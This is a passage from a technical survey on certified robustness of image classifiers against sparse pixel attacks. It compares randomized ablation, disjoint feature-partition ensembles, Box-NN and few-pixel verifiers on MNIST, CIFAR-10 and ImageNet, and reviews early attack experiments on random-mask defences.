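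Jia and colleagues' new formula for the certified number has almost no practical effect. A true vote share must be a whole multiple of $1/\binom{d}{k}$, so they round the lower bound up and the upper bounds down to the nearest multiple. With 4 × 10⁷³ subsets, the rounding is too small to matter, and they report negligible differences in their experiments.

Jia and colleagues also prove that nobody can improve the bound without assuming something about the network. A network could vote for A on every subset containing at least one of the ρ pixels that the attacker will change, then switch all those votes to the runner-up once the pixels change. A would lose Δ and the runner-up would gain Δ, so any lead of 2Δ or less would disappear. The vote shares on the original image are not enough to rule out such a network. Real networks are unlikely to behave this badly, so the true robustness may well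 exceed the certificate, but showing that would require information about the particular network. They leave this to future work.

They also extend the guarantee to systems that return several labels. To push A out of the top three, an attacker must give three other labels at least as many votes as A, so the captured votes have to be split among them. A unanimous vote for A is then safe as long as 1 − Δ > Δ/3, or Δ < 0.75. For MNIST with k = 45, that raises the limit from 11 pixels to 23.

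### Hammoudeh and Lowd's theorem for disjoint subsets

The proof is shorter and uses no probability when the subsets are disjoint. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's feature partition aggregation, each network casts one vote, and every pixel goes to exactly one network. Changing ρ pixels therefore changes at most ρ votes.

Suppose A leads with $n_A$ votes and the runner-up B has $n_B$. The most damaging change to one vote moves it from A to B, which narrows the gap by two. After ρ such changes the gap is still at least $n_A - n_B - 2\rho$. A wins if this number is positive, or if it is zero and the tie rule favours A. Rivals with fewer votes than B are no easier to promote. The certified number of pixels is thus half the gap, rounded down:

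$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{n_A - n_B - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

where t is 1 if the tie rule favours B and 0 if it favours A. With 60 votes against 33, the guarantee covers 13 pixels under either tie rule: 13 switched votes leave A ahead by 47 to 46, and a fourteenth would reverse that. With 60 against 34, the tie rule matters. Thirteen switched votes produce a tie at 47, so the guarantee is 13 pixels if ties favour A and 12 if they favour B. In practice the rule is arbitrary: Hammoudeh and Lowd give ties to the label with the lower index.

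As with random subsets, the bound is exact if an attacker can switch a network's vote to any label by changing one pixel. No vote can certify more than T/2 changed pixels, so larger guarantees require more networks, each trained on fewer pixels.

The theorem adapts an earlier result about training data. In *Deep Partition Aggregation*, Levine and Feizi (2020) divided the training examples among separate networks and proved the same half-the-gap formula for the number of examples an attacker can insert or delete without changing the vote. Feature partition aggregation divides the features among the networks instead.

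### The run-off rule

Under plain voting, networks that vote for neither A nor B add nothing to the guarantee, even if most of them score A higher than B. Hammoudeh and Lowd use this information by adding a run-off election, a rule that Rezaei and colleagues devised for divided training data. In the first round, every network votes as before, and the two labels with the most votes advance. In the second, every network votes for whichever of those two labels it scored higher.

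An attacker can defeat the winner, A, in two ways. The certificate is the number of changes A can withstand against either. The first way is to make another label beat A in the second round. If that label isn't already a finalist, it must also displace the other finalist in the first round, so the harder of these two tasks sets the number for this attack. The second way is to push A out of the top two, which requires two rivals to overtake it. Moving a vote from A to one rival narrows that rival's gap by two and the other rival's by one, and Hammoudeh and Lowd use dynamic programming to find the fewest moves needed.

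Suppose that 100 networks give 40 votes to A, 30 to B, 20 to C and 10 to D, and that ties favour A. Plain voting certifies five pixels. Suppose also that in a run-off between the top two labels, A would beat B by 65 to 35, C by 70 to 30 and D by 80 to 20. Reversing the result against B would take more than 15 changed votes, and reversing it against C or D would take even more. To eliminate A in the first round, both B and C must overtake it. Moving ten votes from A to C leaves A, B and C level at 30, so A survives, but moving an eleventh eliminates it. The run-off therefore certifies ten pixels, twice as many as plain voting, without retraining the networks. The two rules are identical when there are only two labels.

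### Changes to the training data

The guarantee for disjoint subsets also covers attackers who alter features during training. Suppose an attacker can set one pixel position to any value in every training image and in the test image. Only the network that uses this position trains on corrupted data, and only its vote can change. The other T − 1 networks are the same as they would be without the attack, provided that training is deterministic. A feature that the attacker changes both in training and at test time counts only once towards the limit. A 25-pixel guarantee on CIFAR-10 thus holds even if the attacker overwrites the same 25 positions in all 50,000 training images, a total of 1.25 million pixels.

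This matters most when each feature comes from a separate source. Hammoudeh and Lowd give the example of a sensor network, where someone who controls one sensor controls one column of the whole dataset. Randomized ablation offers no guarantee here, because its single network learns from every column.

The guarantee assumes clean labels, because all T networks learn from the same labels and one false label could in principle change every vote. Hammoudeh and Lowd propose giving each label to only one network, which either ignores the other examples or uses them without labels. A false label, like a changed feature, can then change at most one vote, but each network has far fewer labels to learn from.

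### Why overlapping fixed subsets are harder

Both theorems depend only on the number of changed pixels, but with a fixed collection of overlapping subsets, the positions of those pixels matter too. The exact guarantee then depends on which set of pixels can affect the most votes useful to an attacker, and there are about 3 × 10¹⁸ ways to choose eight of 784 pixels. Finding that set is a version of the maximum coverage problem, which is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently.

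Mesterharm, Izmailov and colleagues (2019), in *Subspace Methods That Are Resistant to a Limited Number of Features*, analysed all three arrangements for general classifiers and derived the same count as Levine and Feizi for the case in which every subset votes. They also proved that no collection of subsets of size k can do better against a worst-case attacker. Suppose the attacker has already changed i features and $h_i$ members remain untouched. These members share the d − i unchanged features and use at least k each, so some feature must be in use by at least $h_i k/(d-i)$ of them. The attacker changes that one next, which leaves

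$$h_{i+1} \le h_i\left(1-\frac{k}{d-i}\right)$$

After ρ steps, the untouched share is at most 1 − Δ. The uniform vote over all subsets achieves this bound, so it is optimal.

A random sample of the subsets comes close to this guarantee on average, but Mesterharm and colleagues warn against relying on that average because it describes a single trial in which the attacked features are chosen independently of the sample. A strong adversary can learn which features the sampled members share and target those, so they recommend another method against such an adversary. The warning applies to separately trained networks with fixed random subsets, but not to randomized ablation with fresh masks.

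Defenders can still certify a vote over overlapping feature subsets if they accept a conservative bound. In *Feature Partitioning for Robust Tree Ensembles and their Certification in Adversarial Scenarios*, Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues (2020) count how many correct trees each feature could affect and add up the b largest counts, where b is the number of features the attacker may change. The sum may count a tree more than once, so it can overestimate the damage but never underestimate it. Their basic forest has 2b + 1 trees trained on disjoint feature sets, so an attacker can affect at most b trees, leaving a majority of b + 1. To improve accuracy, they repeat the random partition r times and pool all r(2b + 1) trees. Each feature then affects at most r trees, so at least r(b + 1) trees remain unaffected.

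An untouched majority is a weaker guarantee than a certified answer, though, because in a forest with a single partition, the b + 1 remaining trees secure the right answer only if all of them are right. Hammoudeh and Lowd's formula avoids this weakness by using the actual votes on each image. They also tried overlapping subsets, which slightly outperformed random partitions in some cases but often did worse than evenly spaced ones.

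### Random and disjoint subsets compared

Each pixel belongs to a share k/d of all subsets, so ρ pixels reach at most ρk/d of them, even if no subset contains two. Disjoint subsets of the same size have k = d/T, which turns this limit into ρ/T, exactly the share of networks that ρ pixels can reach. The two designs therefore start out equal. They drift apart as ρ grows, because some of the changed pixels fall into random subsets that already contain another. With 784 pixels and 49 per member:

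| Changed pixels | Random subsets reached | Disjoint networks reached, at worst (T = 16) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 6% |
| 4 | 23% | 25% |
| 8 | 40% | 50% |
| 10 | 48% | 63% |

If the vote is unanimous and ties go to the leading class, changing up to ten pixels cannot change the result with random subsets, compared with eight for disjoint ones. More generally, Mesterharm and colleagues approximate the limit for random subsets as 0.69d/k − 0.5, compared with 0.5d/k for disjoint ones. On counting alone, random subsets are slightly better.

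In practice, other differences can outweigh this advantage. Disjoint subsets give a guarantee with no failure probability and need only T network evaluations per image, while randomized ablation may need 100,000. Hammoudeh and Lowd measured 7 milliseconds per CIFAR-10 image for their method and 5.4 seconds for ablation. But their 115 small networks took about ten times as long to train on one machine as the single ablation network, although the work could be split across machines.

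The quality of the votes probably matters more than any of this. An ablation network has to classify from a huge number of possible pixel subsets, most of which never appear in training. A member of a partition ensemble always receives the same pixel positions, which the designer can space evenly. It can also be any kind of model, including a decision tree, which is hard to train on inputs with missing values. Neither theorem helps if the members cannot classify from few features. Mesterharm and colleagues consider a label that depends jointly on three of 1,000 features, with no redundancy. A random subset needs more than 793 features to have an even chance of including all three, and at that size, changing a single feature alters the input to most of the members.

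### When every pixel may change

An L0 guarantee covers any change to the permitted number of pixels, whether a sticker, scattered dots or a dead patch on a sensor. Within that limit, it holds even against attacks that nobody has invented yet. It does not cover a slight change in brightness across the whole image, which can affect every vote. For random subsets, Δ is then 1, and a label would need a vote share above 1.5, which is impossible.

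The proofs count changed pixels and ignore the size of each change, so they give no stronger guarantee when the changes are small. A step of 1/255 counts as much as a jump from black to white. This is because the proofs assume nothing about the networks and must therefore allow for one that reverses its vote at the smallest change in any pixel it receives.

A guarantee against dense perturbations must therefore limit how strongly small changes affect the votes. Cohen and colleagues do this by adding Gaussian noise to the whole image before each vote. An image and a slightly altered copy then produce nearly the same distribution of noisy images, so the vote shares cannot differ much. Their ImageNet classifier has a certified accuracy of 49% for L2 perturbations shorter than 0.5. This guarantee is of little use against sparse attacks, because changing one colour pixel from black to white is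 a perturbation of length √3, about 1.7.

The two kinds of protection can in principle be combined. Mesterharm and colleagues suggest building the ensemble from members that each tolerate small changes to all their features, so that the vote withstands arbitrary changes to a few features and small changes to the rest. Each member's design and training would have to provide the resistance to small changes, because the counting argument does not provide it.

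## Guaranteed robustness on image benchmarks and its cost in clean accuracy

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, a vote over pixel subsets can guarantee the labels of about half the test images against any change to ten pixels. The methods with the best results so far reduce clean accuracy by three or four percentage points on MNIST and about 20 on CIFAR-10.

### Randomized ablation with more or fewer retained pixels

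In randomized ablation, the defender sets the balance between clean accuracy and robustness by choosing k, the number of pixels that each mask retains. Levine and Feizi tried many values, always with the same k in training and testing. A selection of their results:

| Dataset | k | Clean accuracy | Median guarantee (pixels) | Ceiling (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 74.9% | 0 | 52 |
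| | 20 | 90.3% | 3 | 26 |
| | 30 | 94.7% | 7 | 17 |
| | 45 | 96.7% | 8 | 11 |
| | 60 | 97.8% | 7 | 8 |
| | 100 | 98.8% | 4 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 25 | 68.4% | 6 | 27 |
| | 50 | 74.2% | 7 | 13 |
| | 75 | 78.3% | 7 | 9 |
| | 100 | 80.9% | 6 | 6 |
| | 150 | 85.2% | 4 | 4 |
| ImageNet | 500 | 52.8% | 0 | 69 |
| | 1,000 | 61.0% | 16 | 34 |
| | 2,000 | 62.5% | 11 | 17 |

The ceiling is the largest number of changed pixels that a unanimous vote could withstand under the majority condition. Clean accuracy counts an abstention as an error. Ordinary networks that receive the whole image reach about 99% on MNIST, 93.0% on CIFAR-10 and 76.2% on ImageNet.

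As k increases, clean accuracy keeps rising, but the median guarantee rises and then falls. At first, the correct label's share of the votes grows quickly. On MNIST with k = 20, a median guarantee of three pixels means that the correct label gets only 57% to 60% of the votes on a typical image. With k = 45 it gets 88% to 91%, which more than makes up for each changed pixel appearing in 5.7% of the masks instead of 2.6%. Beyond that point the share has little room to grow, while each changed pixel keeps appearing in more masks. At k = 100 it appears in 12.8% of them, and the correct label would need more than 99.5% of the votes to guarantee robustness against five changed pixels.

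On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee reaches the theorem's upper limit at k = 100 and remains at the limit at k = 150. At least half the test images have the strongest guarantee possible at these settings, so a better network would improve clean accuracy but not the median guarantee.

A guarantee of seven or eight pixels covers about as many changed pixels as it takes to fool an ordinary network. Levine and Feizi cite a sparse attack by Carlini and Wagner that needs to change 8.5 pixels on average to fool an ordinary MNIST network, and 5.9 on CIFAR-10. They suggest that CIFAR-10 is harder to protect because its images are complex and small, so each pixel carries a lot of information about the label.

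The ImageNet guarantee covers the most pixels, 16, but these make up only 0.03% of the image, compared with 1% for the eight pixels on MNIST. The ImageNet results also come from a random sample of 400 test images, which gives the accuracies a margin of error of about five points. The difference between 61.0% at k = 1,000 and 62.5% at k = 2,000 could therefore be due to chance.

### Where the accuracy goes

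The accuracy a classifier loses depends first on how redundant the pixels are. CIFAR-10 photographs are less redundant than MNIST digits, and 75 pixels, over 7% of the image, give only 78.3% accuracy. Even so, single pixels carry some information. In Hammoudeh and Lowd's most extreme test, 1,024 networks each received one pixel of a CIFAR-10 image, and their combined vote was right on 35.5% of test images, compared with 10% for guessing.

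Overfitting also lowers clean accuracy. Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 network with k = 75 classified 99.3% of masked training images correctly, but only 74.1% of masked test images. They had expected masking to prevent memorisation, because the network never received a complete training image and probably never received the same mask on an image twice. Replacing ResNet18 with the larger ResNet50 raised test accuracy at k = 75 by only about one point, to 75.2%. Part of the drop in accuracy on CIFAR-10 may therefore come from having too few training images, and not only from the missing pixels.

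Voting over many masks recovers some of the accuracy lost to masking. At k = 25, the network classifies 57.7% of single masked images correctly, and voting raises accuracy to 68.4%. At k = 150, the gain shrinks to about two points because the predictions differ less often from mask to mask.

The guarantee also depends on whether the network can recognise a hidden pixel. Lee and colleagues (2019) fill hidden pixels with random values. Levine and Feizi put the best median guarantee for this method at four pixels on MNIST and one on ImageNet, compared with eight and 16 for ablation. The ImageNet gap is larger than it looks, because Lee and colleagues count every colour value as a separate feature. Their guarantee therefore covers only one colour value of one pixel, while ablation's covers all the colour values of 16 pixels.

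The method of marking hidden pixels makes little difference. Levine and Feizi also tried filling them with the average brightness of the training set instead of giving them a separate code. On MNIST with k = 45, this lowered clean accuracy from 96.7% to 96.3% and the median guarantee from eight pixels to seven. On CIFAR-10 with k = 75, clean accuracy fell by half a point and the median guarantee stayed at seven pixels. They attribute the small difference to the average being a shade of grey that few real pixels have, so the network can still tell which pixels are missing.

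### Disjoint subsets compared with the tightened ablation

Hammoudeh and Lowd compared their partition method with the improved ablation certificate of Jia and colleagues on the same two datasets. The following table gives the best clean accuracy they list for each method at a given median guarantee. The partition ensembles use the run-off rule. The number of networks T or retained pixels k is in brackets.

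| Median guarantee | CIFAR-10, partition | CIFAR-10, ablation | MNIST, partition | MNIST, ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 pixels | 86.2% (T = 10) | 84.1% (k = 150) | 98.7% (T = 10) | 98.8% (k = 100) |
| 7 pixels | 81.4% (T = 20) | 78.1% (k = 75) | 97.0% (T = 15) | 98.0% (k = 65) |
| 8 pixels | 78.6% (T = 25) | 72.8% (k = 50) | 96.5% (T = 20) | 97.4% (k = 55) |
| 10 pixels | 75.0% (T = 40) | 64.7% (k = 15) | 96.1% (T = 25) | 93.1% (k = 25) |
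| 12 pixels | 66.6% (T = 85) | not reached | 87.2% (T = 60) | not reached |
| 13 pixels | 62.4% (T = 115) | not reached | not reached | not reached |

On CIFAR-10, the partition method is more accurate at every level, and its lead grows from two percentage points to ten. On MNIST, ablation is about one percentage point more accurate at seven and eight pixels, and the partition method is more accurate only at ten pixels or more. Replacing the run-off with plain voting lowers the partition method's largest medians from 13 pixels to 11 on CIFAR-10 and from 12 to 9 on MNIST.

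The partition method's advantage on CIFAR-10 comes from better votes, probably because each network always receives the same pixel positions. With about 50 pixels per member, the partition ensemble (T = 20) has a clean accuracy of 81.4% and a median guarantee of seven pixels, while ablation (k = 50) has 72.8% and eight. Ablation's guarantee is slightly larger here because its random subsets overlap, as expected from the counting argument. With about 25 pixels per member, the partition ensemble is better on both measures, with 75.0% clean accuracy and a median guarantee of ten pixels, compared with 68.1% and nine for ablation.

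A small part of the gap may come from the networks, because Hammoudeh and Lowd's network design reaches 95.4% accuracy on complete CIFAR-10 images, while the one Levine and Feizi used reaches 93.0%.

Larger ensembles don't always give larger guarantees. On CIFAR-10, the median guarantee falls from 13 pixels with 115 networks to 9 with 200 and 5 with 250. Each network in the larger ensembles receives so few pixels that too many votes are wrong, as also happens with very small k in ablation.

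The partition method takes longer to train than ablation but much less time to run. On a desktop computer with one graphics card, training took 17.4 hours for 115 CIFAR-10 networks, compared with 1.7 hours for an ablation network. For MNIST, 60 networks took 2.7 hours and the ablation network took 15 minutes. At the measured speeds, certifying all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images takes 15 hours with ablation and little more than a minute with the partition ensemble, so the ensemble makes up for its extra training time after about that many images.

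### Regularly spaced and random subsets

The results above depend on how the designer divides the pixels. Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested random partitions, with plain voting. With 25 networks on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy was up to 15.6 percentage points higher with regular spacing than with random partitions. At eight changed pixels, for example, it was 53.0%, compared with 42.5% for random partitions. The largest gain on MNIST was 11.9 points.

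The benefit shrinks as the ensemble grows. With 115 networks on CIFAR-10, it was at most 5.8 points, and there was no difference when a single pixel was changed. Each of these networks receives only eight or nine pixels, which are far apart under either scheme. With 80 networks on MNIST, random subsets did better when one pixel was changed, with 72.2% against 68.0%.

Regular spacing also works poorly for some values of T. The method numbers the pixels row by row, and a CIFAR-10 image is 32 pixels wide, so with T = 32 each network would receive a single column. Hammoudeh and Lowd left such values out of their detailed results because they severely reduce the median.

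Giving each network a contiguous block of the image did much worse than giving it a random subset of pixels. The pixels in a block are highly correlated, and many blocks miss the centre, where the object usually is. On a weather dataset, whose features have no spatial arrangement, neither regular nor random subsets were consistently better.

### What the median hides

The median guarantee shows only where the curve of certified accuracy crosses 50%, so two ensembles can have quite different medians and nearly the same certified accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the partition ensemble with 115 networks has a median of 13 pixels because it certifies 50.04% of the 10,000 test images at that level. Certifying five fewer images would have lowered the median to 12. Ablation with k = 10 has a median of 10 pixels, yet it certifies 47.5% of the images at 13. When Hammoudeh and Lowd chose each method's best setting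 for each number of changed pixels, the partition method led the tightened ablation by at most 6.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 12.7 on MNIST.

A higher median can also come with weaker protection against smaller attacks, as the certified accuracies of two MNIST ensembles illustrate:

| Changed pixels | 25 networks (median 10) | 60 networks (median 12) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.1% | 87.2% |
| 4 | 88.7% | 76.6% |
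| 8 | 71.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | 20.3% | 50.5% |
| 16 | 0% | 37.1% |
| 24 | 0% | 12.1% |

A defender who expects at most eight changed pixels should choose 25 networks, despite the lower median. A program that labels every image "1" has a certified accuracy of 11.35% on MNIST, however many pixels the attacker changes, so the 12.1% in the last row is only a slight improvement.

The median also combines the strength of the guarantees with the number of classification errors, because a misclassified image counts as having no guarantee. This distorts the ImageNet results most. With k = 500, Levine and Feizi's classifier is right on about 211 of 400 images. The median over all images is set by the 200th-strongest guarantee, which is among the dozen weakest of those 211 and is zero. Over the correctly classified images alone, the median is 63 pixels, close to the ceiling of 69. For k = 1,000 and k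 = 2,000, the corresponding medians are 33 and 16 pixels, each one pixel below its ceiling. The main problem on ImageNet is classifying images correctly from so few pixels, since the vote is usually almost unanimous when it is right.

### Guarantees against patches

A sticker or a dirty spot changes a group of adjacent pixels, so a defence can assume that the attacker's pixels form one patch. This assumption rules out almost all the sets of pixels that an L0 guarantee has to cover. A 5×5 patch fits into a CIFAR-10 image in 784 positions, whereas there are about 9 × 10⁴⁹ ways to choose any 25 of the image's 1,024 pixels.

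Hammoudeh and Lowd compared general sparse defences with three that assume the attack is confined to a patch. Derandomized smoothing, Levine and Feizi's version of ablation for patches, checks a short list of masks instead of a random sample, so its guarantee has no failure probability. BagCert, by Metzen and Yatsura, is less sensitive to the patch's shape. Interval bound propagation tracks the range of values each neuron can take when a patch covers part of the image. The table gives certified accuracies on CIFAR-10 for a 5×5 square and for the least and most favourable of the eight possible 24-pixel rectangles, from 1×24 to 24×1.

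| Method | 5×5 square | 24 pixels, worst shape | 24 pixels, best shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, run-off (T = 180) | 41.0% | 41.6% | 41.6% |
| Tightened ablation | 36.4% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| Derandomized smoothing | 57.7% | 0% | 72.7% |
| BagCert | 60.0% | 43.1% | 60.2% |
| Interval bound propagation | 30.3% | – | – |

If the defender knows that the attacker will use one square patch, the best specialised methods certify 17 to 19 points more than the partition ensemble. Against a patch of unknown shape, BagCert certifies only 1.5 points more than the ensemble, and derandomized smoothing may certify nothing. The partition guarantee also covers several small patches at once if they total no more than 24 pixels. However, ensembles of about this size classify only 56% to 58% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

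Giving each network regularly spaced pixels does not help against a patch. With 180 networks, the 25 pixels of a 5×5 patch all belong to different networks, so the patch affects as many votes as 25 scattered pixels would. A patch would affect fewer networks if each network were given a contiguous block of pixels, but Hammoudeh and Lowd's networks were least accurate with such blocks.

### Box-NN

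Subset voting is not the only way to obtain an L0 guarantee. Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024), in *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, present a classifier called Box-NN that has no ensemble and no neural network. It stores a collection of labelled boxes, each of which specifies a permitted range for every pixel. The distance from an image to a box is the number of pixels outside their permitted range:

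$$\mathrm{dist}(x, B) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left(x_i \notin [a_i, b_i]\right)$$

The classifier returns the label of the nearest box, measuring distance by the number of pixels that fall outside a box. Changing one pixel alters each distance by at most one, so it narrows the gap between the nearest box and the nearest box with another label by at most two. If 40 pixels fall outside the first box and 70 outside the second, the gap is 30 and the label is safe against any change to 14 pixels. This is the same half-the-gap argument as for disjoint networks, with single pixels in place of networks.

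Learning good boxes is the hard part because a box distance is a whole number, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and can't guide training. Pal and colleagues start with small boxes around randomly chosen training images, then replace this distance with a smooth penalty that grows as a pixel moves further outside its range.

Box-NN has a median guarantee of 13 pixels on MNIST, one more than the best partition ensemble. On Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale clothing images, it reaches 22 pixels against 16 for ablation, though Pal and colleagues compared it there only with the original version of ablation. Despite these higher medians, Box-NN certifies fewer images than its rivals at small attack sizes. Feature subsampling already lost little clean accuracy on both datasets, but Pal and colleagues give no results for the colour photographs in CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that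 boxes become harder to learn on more complicated data.

The design comes from a theorem about when robust classifiers can exist at all. If some classifier withstands changes to any ε of n pixels with an error of at most δ, then for at least one class, a share of at least 1 − δ of the images lies in a region with volume at most

$$C \, e^{-\varepsilon^2/n}$$

where the whole image space has volume 1 and C depends on the classifier. For 13 of 784 pixels, the exponential factor is 0.81, which is hardly a restriction. For 100 pixels it is about three millionths. The theorem therefore says little about guarantees of the size achieved so far, and becomes informative only for much stronger ones.

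### Verifying ordinary networks

A verifier takes a trained network as it is and tries to prove, one image at a time, that no change to t pixels alters the classification. This avoids the loss of accuracy from hiding pixels, but the number of pixel combinations to check grows very fast with t. There are 784 ways to choose one pixel in an MNIST image and 2.4 trillion ways to choose five.

*Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024) reduces the work with a verifier called CoVerD. It chooses sets of more than t pixels so that every group of t pixels lies inside at least one set. If CoVerD proves that no change to the pixels in a set can alter the network's classification, every group inside that set is safe. If the proof fails, CoVerD splits the set and tries again. On average, it was 2.8 times as fast as its predecessor, Calzone, for four changed pixels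 and 5.1 times as fast for five.

Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen (2025), in *Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks*, speed up CoVerD further by taking into account that only t pixels in a set can change at once. Verifiers repeatedly compute how low a weighted sum of pixels can fall. In the paper's worked example, the sum is 3.95 on the original image, and changes to its three pixels could lower it by up to 1.4, 3 and 11.55. The lowest value is −12 if all three may change, but −10.6 if only two may, because only the two largest reductions count. These tighter bounds let CoVerD check larger sets in one step. It ran 1.24 to 7.07 times faster on its hardest benchmarks, depending on the network.

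The results also provide a rare exact measurement of robustness without subsampling. For the first 100 test images of each dataset, Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen report how many the network labels correctly and how many remain correct under every possible one-pixel change. A large convolutional MNIST network labelled 97 correctly, of which 94 remained correct. An adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network labelled 70 correctly, of which 61 remained correct. Hammoudeh and Lowd's ensemble of 25 regularly spaced CIFAR-10 networks, with plain voting, had a clean accuracy of 78.7% and a certified accuracy of 76.1% at one changed pixel. The ensemble therefore loses far less accuracy to one changed pixel than the single CIFAR-10 network, although the networks also differ in size and training, so subsampling does not explain the whole gap.

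Verification still takes a lot of computation. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen used eight graphics cards and allowed up to five hours per image, but verification still timed out on some images. Subset voting certifies more pixels within seconds because its proof only requires counting votes, not analysing the inside of a network.

### Identifying the changed features

When an attacker changes more features than the guarantee covers and the label flips, the votes can still help to locate the changes. EnsembleSHAP, the method of Wang and Jia, scores each feature by how often the subsets containing it vote for the label that the system returned:

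$$\alpha_i = \frac{1}{d}\,\Pr\left(h(z) = \hat{y} \mid x_i \in z\right)$$

Here z is a random subset of the d features, h(z) is the network's vote on it and ŷ is the returned label. The system has already collected these votes to make its prediction, so computing the scores adds only about 0.03 seconds.

An attacker can change the vote only on subsets that contain an altered feature. To make a wrong label win, the attacker has to gain votes on those subsets, which tends to raise the altered features' scores. Wang and Jia use this to guarantee that if an attacker flips the label by changing at most a given number of features, at least a certain number of the changed features must be among the highest-scoring ones. The guaranteed share rises when the system reports more of the highest-scoring features and falls when the attacker may change more features.

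Wang and Jia's main experiments with EnsembleSHAP use text, with words as features and 80% of the words hidden from each member. On film reviews into which an attacker had inserted trigger words, EnsembleSHAP's five highest-scoring words included on average 89% of the triggers, compared with 49% for Shapley values, a standard method of explaining predictions. Wang and Jia also apply EnsembleSHAP to image patches. It does not increase the number of changes that the label can withstand, but a defender can use it to look for the changes once that number has been exceeded.

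## First attack experiments on networks that see random pixels

The counting proofs do not cover dense perturbations, so any claim of protection against those depends on attack experiments. The first experiments, from 2016 to 2021, all reported large gains. But most combined random pixels with another defence, and several used attacks that random masks weaken, so it is hard to tell how much of each gain came from subsampling.

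### An attack with one guessed mask

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2016), in *Adversary Resistant Deep Neural Networks with an Application to Malware Detection*, hid random features in both training and testing three years before Hosseini and colleagues did. They assumed that an attacker who knows the network and the drop rate can do no better than guess one mask, compute the gradient under it, and change the pixels it retains in a single step. Their results with half the pixels hidden and changes of 0.15 per pixel value:

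| Training method | MNIST, clean | MNIST, attacked | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4% | 8.2% | 73.6% | 19.5% |
| Dropout | 98.6% | 19.5% | 81.1% | 17.4% |
| Adversarial training | 97.5% | 67.7% | 80.6% | 34.0% |
| Random masks | 96.8% | 83.7% | 74.0% | 67.9% |
| Random masks and adversarial training | 96.1% | 91.3% | 74.1% | 71.0% |

This attack is weak because it perturbs only about half of the pixels that reach the network. The guessed mask leaves half the pixels unaltered, and the system's own mask is independent of it. An L∞ limit would allow the attacker to alter every pixel. Wang and colleagues argue that the random mask makes the necessary derivative impossible to compute, but an attacker can average derivatives over many masks, which they did not try. They also did not test a network trained with masks but given whole images at test time,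 which would show whether the gain comes from training or from hiding pixels during the attack.

Masking appears to preserve accuracy on CIFAR-10 only because the ordinary network was poor. Dropout, which switches off random units inside the network during training, reached 81.1%, about seven points more than masking.

The method was originally meant for malware detection. With 80% of the features hidden, the network caught 62.3% of altered malware, up from 30.0%. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (Podschwadt and Takabi, 2019) later compared this defence with three others on two sets of Android apps. All except adversarial training worked less well on malware than on images.

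### Recognising images from a tenth of the pixels

Hosseini and colleagues presented pixel dropping at a computer vision workshop in June 2019 and described the work as preliminary. They used the 110-layer network ResNet-110 for CIFAR-10 and the much shallower ResNet-20 for GTSRB. They gave each image a new mask on every pass through the training data.

ResNet-110 reached 93.9% accuracy on whole CIFAR-10 images. When it was trained and tested at a drop rate of 90%, it reached 81.1%, while a 56-layer version reached 79.4% and a 20-layer version 75.2%. Accuracy rose to 83.0% when the training drop rate varied at random between 0% and 100% and the test rate stayed at 90%. Accuracy on traffic signs fell by only about four points at this rate.

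For each dataset, Hosseini and colleagues took one network trained with varied drop rates and attacked it at several test drop rates. The weights were the same each time, so differences in robustness between drop rates cannot come from differences in training.

### Attacks averaged over ten masks

Their attack was projected gradient descent with the following limits:

| Dataset | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
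| CIFAR-10 | 3% of pixels (about 31) | 1 | 16/255 |
| GTSRB | 3% of pixels | 512/255 (about 2) | 32/255 |

Hosseini and colleagues scale pixel values from −1 to 1. If their limits on dense perturbations use the same scale, the numbers are twice the usual ones for CIFAR-10 but equal the same limits, 0.5 and 8/255, on a scale from 0 to 1.

At each step, the attacker estimates the average gradient

$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}_M\left[\nabla_X\, \ell(X \circ M, y) \circ M\right]$$

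from ten random masks. Here M contains a 1 for each retained value and a 0 for each hidden one, and ∘ multiplies entry by entry. Hosseini and colleagues tried two loss functions, and aimed either at any wrong label or at a chosen one. They reported whichever attack worked best, and gave the results as plots.

In the plots for dense perturbations, subsampling improves accuracy under attack on both datasets, and higher drop rates improve it further. But the attack also gets weaker as the drop rate rises. At a drop rate of 50%, at least one of the ten masks almost always includes a given colour value. At 90%, all ten hide it with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, so at any one step the attacker has no gradient for about a third of the values. Later steps fill some of these gaps, but the paper does not give the number of steps. Part of the benefit of high drop rates may therefore come from using too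 few masks. The paper does not check this, which would require increasing the number of masks and steps until accuracy stops falling.

The experiments also lack a control in which the attacker knows the mask. This would show how much of the gain comes from the attacker's uncertainty, as Hosseini and colleagues suggest, and how much comes from the network receiving fewer pixels.

For sparse perturbations, Hosseini and colleagues added a rule that rejects an image if its entropy exceeds a threshold. Entropy measures how evenly a network spreads its probabilities over the labels, and it tended to be higher for the altered images. The researchers set the threshold so that clean accuracy falls by one percentage point. In another version, the system first averages the probabilities over ten masks.

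The plots show that accuracy under sparse attack rises with the drop rate even without rejection. Rejection lowers accuracy on clean images by one point but raises accuracy under attack by more than that. At high drop rates, with both averaging and rejection, accuracy under attack is about as high as clean accuracy.

This last result is due in large part to how they set the threshold. Averaging raises clean accuracy, and they set the threshold for the averaged version so that clean accuracy can fall to one point below that of a single run. In Levine and Feizi's CIFAR-10 experiments, voting over masks that keep about a tenth of the pixels raised accuracy by three points. With a similar gain, the system could reject about 4% of clean images that it would otherwise label correctly, instead of 1%. Testing averaging without rejection would separate the effect of averaging from that of rejection.

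None of the attacks explicitly tried to keep the entropy low, although those aimed at a chosen label may have done so as a side effect. An attacker who knows about the threshold would look for a confident wrong answer.

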